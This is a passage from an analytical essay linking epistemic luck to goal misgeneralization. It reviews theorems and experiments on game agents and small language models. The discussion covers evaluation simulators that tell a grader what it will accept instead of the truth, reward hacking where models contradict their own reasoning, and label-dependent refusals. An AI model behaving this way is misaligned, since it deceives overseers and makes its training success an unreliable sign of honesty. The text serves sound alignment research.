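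Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes on $S$ but does make them on some distribution outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on $S$, it may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof applies Lemma 1 to the goals of giving the most probable true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. These goals have the same optimal policies in training but conflict where the evaluator makes mistakes. Under this theorem, unlike Theorem 5.1, the developers may still get an honest agent.

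An evaluation simulator from such a training run resembles Henry among the barn façades, as model B did in the earlier example, because its answers depend on the subject matter and go wrong only where the grader does. Friedl and colleagues also draw on a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent's model of the environment approaches the true one as the agent approaches full robust capability, provided that the best policy depends on the environment. The theorem helps explain how such a simulator could represent the truth while giving a false answer.

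However, environmental luck requires that the failure could *easily* have happened, while Theorem 5.2 requires only that it happens somewhere in $I$. The framework has no measure of how close one distribution is to another, so it treats remote failures the same as nearby ones. Almost any real grader errs in some conceivable distribution, so the theorem applies even to a simulator whose grader will never err in actual use, although its successes there would not be lucky. Developers would have to add information about deployment to tell whether a simulator's successes are lucky.

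### Whether the formalism can express intervening luck

The definition of ambiguity considers whether optimal policies coincide, but not why. In the earlier example with three models, one model picked the longest option and another picked the option its grader would accept. Rewarding either length or acceptance would lead to the same optimal policies in training as rewarding truth. Lemma 1 therefore applies to both models in the same way, although the first succeeded through intervening luck and the second through environmental luck.

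The diagrams contain more information than this definition uses, because their arrows show what depends on what. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use similar diagrams in *The Reasons that Agents Act* to define which outcomes an agent intends. In their simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop watering them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

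Ward and colleagues do not discuss luck, but their definition of intention can distinguish the two models. Suppose someone guaranteed that a different option was true. The first model would still prefer the longest option, so the truth of its answers is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. If the second model's grader checked the facts directly, the different option would serve that model equally well, because the grader would accept it. The second model therefore intends to answer truly, as a means to acceptance.

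The result changes if the grader relies on a textbook. If a different option were true but the textbook stayed the same, the grader would not accept that option, so truth becomes a side effect for the second model too. Its answers would still depend on the subject matter, unlike the first model's. Intention is therefore only a partial substitute for Pritchard's ability condition. The formalism can express intervening luck if one asks directly whether the answer would change with the truth while irrelevant features, such as length, stayed the same. But this requires the right diagram, and a model's behaviour in training may fit several different diagrams.

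### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The paper also assumes that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it. Observers see the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results, but not its model. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if they can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one.

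In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, with the goal of making as many patients healthy as possible. A blood-pressure reading, $Z$, is either 0 or 1. The observers know how often each combination occurs among patients whose reading is 1:

| | $Z=1$, healthy | $Z=1$, not healthy | $Z=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that fixes $Z$ at 1. The observers know how the 40% of patients whose reading was already 1 respond to each treatment. They have never seen the other 60% with that reading, so the AI might believe anything about how those patients would respond. It could expect treatment 1 to make between 40% and 100% of all patients healthy, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. The advantage it sees in treatment 1 is therefore between $0.4-0.8=-0.4$ and $1-0.2=0.8$. Since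 this range includes both negative and positive values, the observers cannot rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues generalises this calculation. If the treatments worked as well as before on patients with a natural reading of 1, but these patients made up more than two thirds of the total, the observers could rule out treatment 0. Observing the agent in more environments can also narrow the range. But if the agent learns that something about $Z$ has changed but not how, the observers can't rule anything out from its past behaviour.

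The medical AI has the goal its developers intended. If it chose the worse treatment, that would be a capability failure caused by a false belief about the unfamiliar patients. Good behaviour in training can therefore leave both an agent's goals and its beliefs undetermined.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a proxy, its own concept of health. They assume that a patient who is healthy by the intended measure is also healthy by the proxy with a probability of at least 90%. The lower bound on the advantage of treatment 1 then falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$, and the bound for treatment 0 from $-0.8$ to $-0.82$. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended measure, both bounds fall to $-1$, the lowest possible value, and observers can learn nothing about the AI's choice from its behaviour. The calculation uses the correlation between the proxy and the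 intended measure only for patients the observers have seen. It is therefore less restrictive than Friedl and colleagues suggest when they describe the analysis as limited to proxies that remain correlated with the intended goal under a shift.

### What "may" leaves out

The "may" in Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 has no probability attached. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either one. Under this definition, an evaluation simulator could emerge from every training run or from one in a billion. The results show that developers who know only that an agent performed optimally in training have no guarantee that it is honest, but they do not show that it is probably dishonest.

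*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. It argues that a finite set of tests may fail to identify a model's alignment if the model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. The argument assumes that some hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour on every test and different behaviour elsewhere. This is plausible for a large network, but the argument does not establish how much weight each hypothesis deserves.

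Actual training has inductive biases, so it is not indifferent. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict which rules it favours. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, counting both the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its predictions. Let $L$ be the length of a rule's description and $d$ the average number of extra bits it costs per example. With $N$ examples, a network should prefer a robust rule to a simpler shortcut when

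$$N(d_{\rm shortcut}-d_{\rm robust}) > L_{\rm robust}-L_{\rm shortcut}.$$

If the robust rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, it becomes preferable after 2,000 examples. Under goal-environment ambiguity, the shortcut predicts the training data equally well, so the robust rule saves nothing. On this account, the simpler rule is then preferable however many examples there are.

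Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable shortcut. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In a second set-up, networks given still more data switched from shape to watermarks, which were harder to learn but more informative in training. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated at 0.976. This is good evidence that the choice of rule can be predictable, though the task was simple and the researchers could separate the cues cleanly.

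It is less clear whether simplicity favours honesty. Christiano and colleagues hoped that translating what a system already represents might be easier than simulating a person. But they also suspected that for a sufficiently complex system, looking consistent to people could take less computation than translating everything it represents, though they called that argument far from watertight.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose random checks that limit the probability that a bad model passes. If that limit is 5%, a model that passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how common bad models were to begin with. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when a model that meets the training requirements will also meet other requirements. Answering that question would require a theory of what training favours.

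Developers can also try to remove the ambiguity. Lemma 1 no longer applies to a pair of goals once training includes a distribution in which their optimal policies differ, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that use such situations. But the lemma assumes optimal agents, and a real model may keep a proxy goal that rarely lowers its reward in training.

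## Experiments with small game-playing agents

In a simple video game, researchers can train an agent while the goal stays in one kind of place, then move the goal and see where the agent goes. The game's code always awards points correctly for reaching the goal, so if the agent pursues the wrong goal, that comes from what it learned and not from grading errors. A program generates the levels at random so that the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

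### The coin at the end of the level

The first demonstrations date from 2021. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

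Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how little the coin influenced the agent. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude policy that chose at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

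Langosco and colleagues compared how often their agent ran into the coin with an estimate for an agent that could not see it. Their agent ran into the coin somewhat more often than the estimate, so the coin may have had a slight effect on it.

The researchers also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. The agent consisted of an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall, both of which had led to the coin in training.

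In training, this agent succeeded without responding to the coin. The level generator always put the coin at the end, so the agent could hardly have missed it. In terms of the four cells, these successes were arranged, like Temp's readings of his broken thermometer. They would have been intervening luck if the generator could easily have put the coin elsewhere. The coins that the agent picked up after the move were intervening luck, because it got through the level by skill but the coin lay in its path by chance.

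The remedy suggested earlier for this kind of proxy, breaking the coincidence while keeping the same source of marks, worked here. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

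### Cheese in the corner of a maze

A second game produced a less clear-cut proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

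Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked at some square, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Its choice depended partly on distance. A statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even for routes of the same length, which suggests that the agent pursued cheese when it appeared close by.

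Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and eleven of them tracked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with the numbers the network computed for a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids was often enough to send the agent to the matching part of the maze.

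These interventions test the ability question more directly than a score does, because they change little except where the network represents the cheese as being. They show that this agent responded to the cheese, though not consistently. It succeeded through its ability to find cheese when it turned towards nearby cheese, but by chance when it headed for the corner and met cheese on the way. The agent therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cells, which treat responding to the goal as all or nothing. A trained network can respond to the goal in some places and not in others.

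### Yellow lines and yellow gems

In the third experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in the maze, so location could not serve as a proxy. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to it. If the developers had wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

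Unlike the coin agent, this agent detected its target, the line, and went to it wherever it was. It recognised the line by its colour, which nothing else in the training mazes shared, much as Henry recognises barns by how they look from the road. Its trips to the yellow line seem sound as long as no yellow gems are likely to turn up. In mazes where the agent could easily have met a yellow gem instead, it would reach the line by environmental luck. Kelp's objection about Henry applies here too, since someone could insist that recognising a line includes telling it apart from other yellow things.

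Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether the agent had been choosing colour over shape. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so agents often could not have chosen the line. If the two objects vanish independently, an agent with no preference would pick the gem in about 65% of trials. That is well below the original 89%, so the flaw weakens the original result but does not fully explain it.

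They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

How computers store colour largely explains this result. The agent receives a picture as three grids, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line from either grid alone. An agent that relies on the red grid hardly detects a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and the line's shape may then determine which one it goes to. The apparent preference for colour was therefore partly a failure to detect the green line.

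By this reasoning, the red line should have divided the agents as the green line did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the maze's background textures, which contain uneven amounts of the three colours, caused the difference. They trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one. Their choices in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

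The theory is still incomplete. Agents that trained to reach a red line on a black background could have used only the red grid. When they were offered a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in that grid, about half chose the line and half chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected all of them to choose the line and could not explain why they didn't.

These results do not change the agent's classification, since it still found its target by one of the target's real features, but they do affect which decoys would fool it. A developer who had concluded that the agent followed yellow would have guarded against yellow objects, although a particular agent might have been following anything with enough green in it.

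### The same training with a different random seed

The 100 agents in each of these groups had the same design, game and reward. They differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and determines which levels the agent encounters. Which grid an agent came to rely on was therefore a matter of chance, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek use the word "luck" for outcomes that depend only on the seed.

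This is luck in training, like that of the developers who happened to get an honest model from one run in twenty. The luck ends when training ends, and an agent that follows green lines does so reliably. The researchers measured each agent's choices over 1,000 levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such an agent arises once in 512 runs, a researcher who trained 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of never seeing one. Langosco and colleagues had reported that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds, but a few seeds can't rule out a rare outcome, and most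 seeds happen to agree on the test they used, which involved a red line.

Findings about one trained network may therefore not hold for a retrained copy. This applies to the cheese agent too, although Mini and colleagues found mostly similar behaviour in more than a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions.

### Predicting goals from the order of training

Which features an agent pursues depends only partly on chance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict these features from what the agent had trained on. Their goal objects came in three colours and four shapes. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of each on a second goal, for 108 agents in all. They trained another 190 agents with distractors, extra objects that gave no reward, for a total of 298. They then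 tested each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape.

Nothing in training had required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference:

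$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This shows that each agent had fairly coherent preferences, but not that anyone could have foreseen them, because the scores came from the agent's own behaviour in other tests.

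Some patterns did connect the preferences to training. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour did, the reverse of the yellow gem result, but this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and showed little preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest influence.

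Early goals also persisted. An agent that first trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and kept it from learning to value the new feature as much. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

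Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a model that they call latent policy gradients. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features. Training raises the weights of the current goal's features until the goal's value reaches some level $c$. If $\phi$ lists the goal's features as ones and all other features as zeros, the weights change from $w$ to

$$w' = w + \frac{c-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

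Suppose $c$ is 1 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a weight of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only the other 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The final weights are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for diamond and 0.25 for cross. Training on the red cross alone would have given cross a weight of 0.5. The agent now values its old goal at 1.25 and its current one at only 1, although its training score in the second stage would not show this.

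The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. Fitted to all the agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object from the training history in 87.71% of cases when reaching neither object counted as a third outcome, and in 79.03% when those episodes were excluded. A version that used only the latest goal was right in 77.28% and 71.69% of cases, respectively. The training history therefore mattered, but its order mattered less, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model.

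These percentages measure how well the model fits agents that were used to set its parameters. Its error hardly rose on agents left out of the fitting, and a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training still did far better than chance on agents with two. These two results are better evidence that the model can predict. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond might be an accident of two runs. The averages over many agents are less sensitive to such accidents.

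The results help with the safety question because they indicate which other objects could draw an agent away from the goal. But we cannot infer from an agent's coherent preferences which kind of luck explains its earlier successes. In the mazes without distractors, an agent could find a red cross by its colour or by its shape, and either way it would be responding to the goal object.

### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

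Randomising 2% of coin positions was enough in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues investigate how small this share can be in general. They call one complete layout of the game a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, and $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than $C$ below the best possible on the intended goal.

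In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of $C$-distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Lemma 1 concerned training in which the two goals never disagreed. Here they may disagree occasionally, and training may stop at any policy whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, ordinary training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best score in deployment. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training tolerates an average loss of 0.02,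 the policy passes. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than half a point on each, its average loss there is more than 0.45. Like Lemma 1, the theorem shows only that this can happen.

Their proposed alternative relies on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score that the policy $\pi$ actually gets. Writing $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected score on level $\theta$, the regret is

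$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary chooses the levels on which the policy has the most regret, and training tries to make that maximum regret small. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for cheese. The second theorem is that any policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best score in deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels deployment contains. This holds because the lowest possible maximum regret is zero when the agent can see the whole level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has at most $\varepsilon$ regret on any mixture. The guarantee can be weaker if the agent sees only part of the level.

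Choosing levels with low scores instead of high regret does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the cheese game, the adversary mostly picked mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can score in those mazes, so the agents learned almost nothing.

The experiments tested ordinary training and several regret-based methods in three purpose-built games. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lay in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned points only for the chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Langosco and colleagues had found that agents in a similar game collected surplus keys before opening the remaining chests.

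| Game | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All methods worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Worked at shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Depended heavily on how well the method estimated regret |

The most flexible adversary edited existing levels to make similar ones. When it was also given the best possible score on each level, it worked in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. Developers of more complicated systems would rarely know that score, so a more realistic version used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, this made the flexible adversary do worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom does well by chance when chests are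 scarce, so its best past score was low and the method underestimated its regret.

When the original training set had no distinguishing levels, the adversary could succeed only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Extra training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training on 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

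These thresholds are specific to particular games and should not be used as general safety margins. The agent in Cheese on a Dish received the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had only one channel, even ordinary training worked fairly well with very few distinguishing levels.

### Whether the two remedies differ

In the earlier example with three models, the suggested remedy for intervening luck was to break the coincidence, and the one for environmental luck was to add misleading cases and a better source of marks. These games don't need a better source of marks, because the reward is already correct on every level. To correct an agent that follows yellow, developers would add yellow gems to its training mazes and leave the reward alone. Both remedies then consist of adding levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended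 goal, and they differ only in which levels to add.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe Cheese in the Corner as their version of Langosco and colleagues' first maze and Cheese on a Dish as their version of the maze with the yellow line. The second match is imperfect, because colour is a feature of the line itself, whereas a dish is a separate object that happens to be where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese and leaves the dish, an agent that follows dishes ignores the cheese. The agent is like the farmer who looks at a dog with a sheep behind it. Both cheese games therefore test proxies that do not respond to the goal. Their results do not show that one remedy works against both kinds of luck, and the difference between 10% and 1% cannot be used to compare the two kinds.

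A proper test would train one agent with the goal object always in the same place and another with the object in random places and no lookalikes. Each would then get added levels, either with the object moved or with lookalikes present and the object's placement unchanged. Moving the object should help only the first agent. Adding lookalikes should help only the second, since an agent that just runs to the right would still reach a coin at the end of the level, however many false coins were elsewhere.

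Existing experiments cover half of this comparison, though in different games. Moving the coin corrected the coin agent. The yellow line was in random places throughout training, but the agent still followed colour. No study here reports the other half, which is whether a distractor that shares a feature with the goal makes agents rely on that feature less. Brown and Young trained agents with distractors but do not report this result.

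Their model does predict such an effect. Suppose that an agent reaches the goal with probability $p_g$, the distractor with probability $p_d$ and neither with probability $p_0$. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, then, apart from a common factor, training changes the weight of a feature

- that only the goal has by $1-p_g$,
- that only the distractor has by $-p_d$,
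- that both have by $1-p_g-p_d=p_0$.

Suppose the goal is a yellow line and the distractor is a yellow gem. If an agent reaches the line 50% of the time, the gem 40% and neither 10%, training would strengthen its preference for lines five times as fast as its preference for yellow. Once the agent always reached one of the two objects, its preference for yellow would stop growing but would not shrink, so an agent with a long history of following yellow might keep some of that preference. Without the gem, the two preferences would grow at the same rate.

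None of these experiments tests what happens when the reward itself is wrong on the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on those levels, and their guarantee depends on that assumption. If a fallible grader supplied the reward, a policy that always satisfied the grader would have no measured regret on any level, so the adversary would not favor the levels on which the grader was mistaken.

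## Training experiments with language models

Unlike the coin agent that ran to the right, a language model can usually produce explanations for its behaviour. Researchers can use these explanations as evidence alongside the behaviour itself, although the two do not always agree.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, rebuilt the coin experiment in text. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train small language models from three families. Some models trained on questions whose right answer was always option A, while others trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but they earned reward only for choosing the right option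 and using the right format, so the reward was correct on every question.

The researchers then tested both groups on 135 new questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, got 67% right when trained on shuffled options. When trained instead on questions where A was always right, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Some larger models kept most of their accuracy after the same training.

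Several of the affected models could still do the mathematics. One worked out that a juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then chose A. According to a second language model used as a judge, Qwen2.5 3B reached the right answer in its reasoning but chose a wrong option on 66% of the test questions, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which required the right number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%.

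Like the coin agent, these models succeeded in training because of how the researchers had arranged it, with the right answer always in the same place. The coin agent had never learned to look for coins, but some of these models had the relevant ability, used it and then ignored the result. In training, whenever their reasoning was right, it agreed with the option they chose, so a developer reading their answers would have had no sign that the choice did not depend on the reasoning.

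The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This is only one question, but swapping the options changes only their position, so the result is good evidence that the choice depended on position.

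Training for 200 more steps on shuffled options broke the coincidence, but this corrected some models more than others. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 3B almost never contradicted its own reasoning, while Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when killing was option A.

### Alice and Bob

A coincidence in training can also lead a model to keep using an ability, but only in some situations. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this was bound to happen. They use "conditional policy" to mean a way of responding that differs between kinds of task.

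The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, another small language model, and trained it to imitate two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Each question was multiple-choice and began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, while Bob does the reverse. They used 375 questions and wrote four example replies for each, one for every combination of character and label. After this stage, the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

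They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 480 questions, all labelled A, rewarding right answers whichever name the model gave. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to 0. The model now replied as Alice almost every time. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The two sets contained identical questions, so the fall in accuracy on B cannot be due to harder questions.

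The original Gemma model had scored 65% before this training, so the rise on A did not come from new knowledge either. Reinforcement learning mostly changed which character replied. The much larger Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern, rising from 46% to 92% on A and falling from 44% to 0% on B.

### Which policies training promotes

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of training. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted average over fixed policies:

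$$p(y\mid x)=w_1\pi_1(y\mid x)+\dots+w_N\pi_N(y\mid x).$$

Each weight $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and the weights add up to 1. Training can change only the numbers $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training tasks and $\bar R$ is the average reward of the whole mixture, then $\eta_i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i=w_i(r_i-\bar R).$$

Policies that do better than the current average therefore gain weight, and the others lose it. Under their proposition, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best available reward shrinks towards zero. When two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead, measured as the ratio of their weights.

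The experiment with Alice and Bob illustrates only the first part, because only Alice did well on A. To see why the second part matters, suppose the mixture also contained Carol, a policy that answers correctly on both sets. Alice and Bob start with 45% of the weight each and Carol with 10%. On questions labelled A, Alice and Carol always earn the reward and Bob never does. By the time Bob's share has fallen to 1%, the equation gives Alice about 96% and Carol about 3%. Carol is the policy the developers would want, but it loses most of its share despite a perfect score. If Carol had started with a larger share than Alice, it would also have ended with a larger one.

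According to Lemma 1, training *may* produce an agent with the wrong goal when two goals fit equally well. This invented case adds that, in a simplified setup, the outcome depends on which of the tied policies the model was more likely to follow before training. The actual mixture contained no Carol, so the experiment shows that training selected one narrow policy over another, but not that it would favor a narrow policy over a general one. An ordinary language model has no reason to refuse questions because of their label, so it presumably starts out much more likely to follow a policy like Carol's than either narrow one.

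A similar limit applies to a version with dates. Questions were labelled with years from 2024 to 2027, and each of three policies answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The model mostly followed the 2024 cutoff at first. After training on questions labelled 2025, it followed the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, and after training on 2026, it followed the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. The example illustrates how developers could keep updating a model on recent tasks and still see it fail on the next year's. But none of the three policies answered questions from 2027, so changing their weights could not have raised accuracy on that year.

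A six-label version of the experiment mixed twenty policies, each of which answered on three labels and refused on the rest. After training on A, D and F, the model scored about 60% on those three and zero on B, C and E. Only one of the twenty policies answered on all three training labels, and it replaced the others.

Explicit labels and names were not essential. When Barzdukas and colleagues dropped the labels and used two different question collections, training on one collection raised accuracy on it from 17% to 34% and lowered accuracy on the other from 37% to 0%. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training on questions labelled B, which the Chinese policy answered correctly, made the model also reason in Chinese on 95% of questions labelled A. Its accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11% because the Chinese policy refused to answer those questions.

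The researchers say their set-up is artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. They also found it hard to remove all the simplifications at once. They offer the results as proof that models that succeed in training can fail systematically elsewhere, but make no claim about how often this happens.

### Competence that depends on a label

Alice's right answers come from real competence. If someone changes the question but keeps label A, the answer changes to match, so the behaviour passes the test for ability. It fails the test for safety if questions labelled B could easily turn up, because the model's successes on A are then a matter of environmental luck. If the developers make sure that every question carries label A, the successes are safe, but only because of that precaution.

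The comparison with Henry is imperfect because Henry would mistake a façade for a barn through being unable to distinguish them, whereas the model goes wrong on B because it can tell the labels apart. Sharper eyesight would help Henry, but a better grasp of the labels would not improve the model's answers on B. Adding questions labelled B to the training and rewarding right answers to them could help if the model still sometimes answered them.

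In this respect the model resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who knows how to give anyone the right change and does so wherever it is profitable. The model evidently has the knowledge to answer questions that don't carry label A, since it can answer the same questions once they do, but it lacks a disposition to use that knowledge. This is a reply to the possible objection that the relevant ability is answering questions under any label, and that the model lacks it. Pritchard's two conditions do not include a separate requirement for such a disposition, perhaps because a person with good eyesight normally uses it.

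The label also differs from answer position in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the model used position to choose its answer. The label only determined whether the model would answer. Either kind of dependence is compatible with high scores in training. Changing the question would reveal that a model always chooses A, while changing the label would reveal Alice's dependence on it.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

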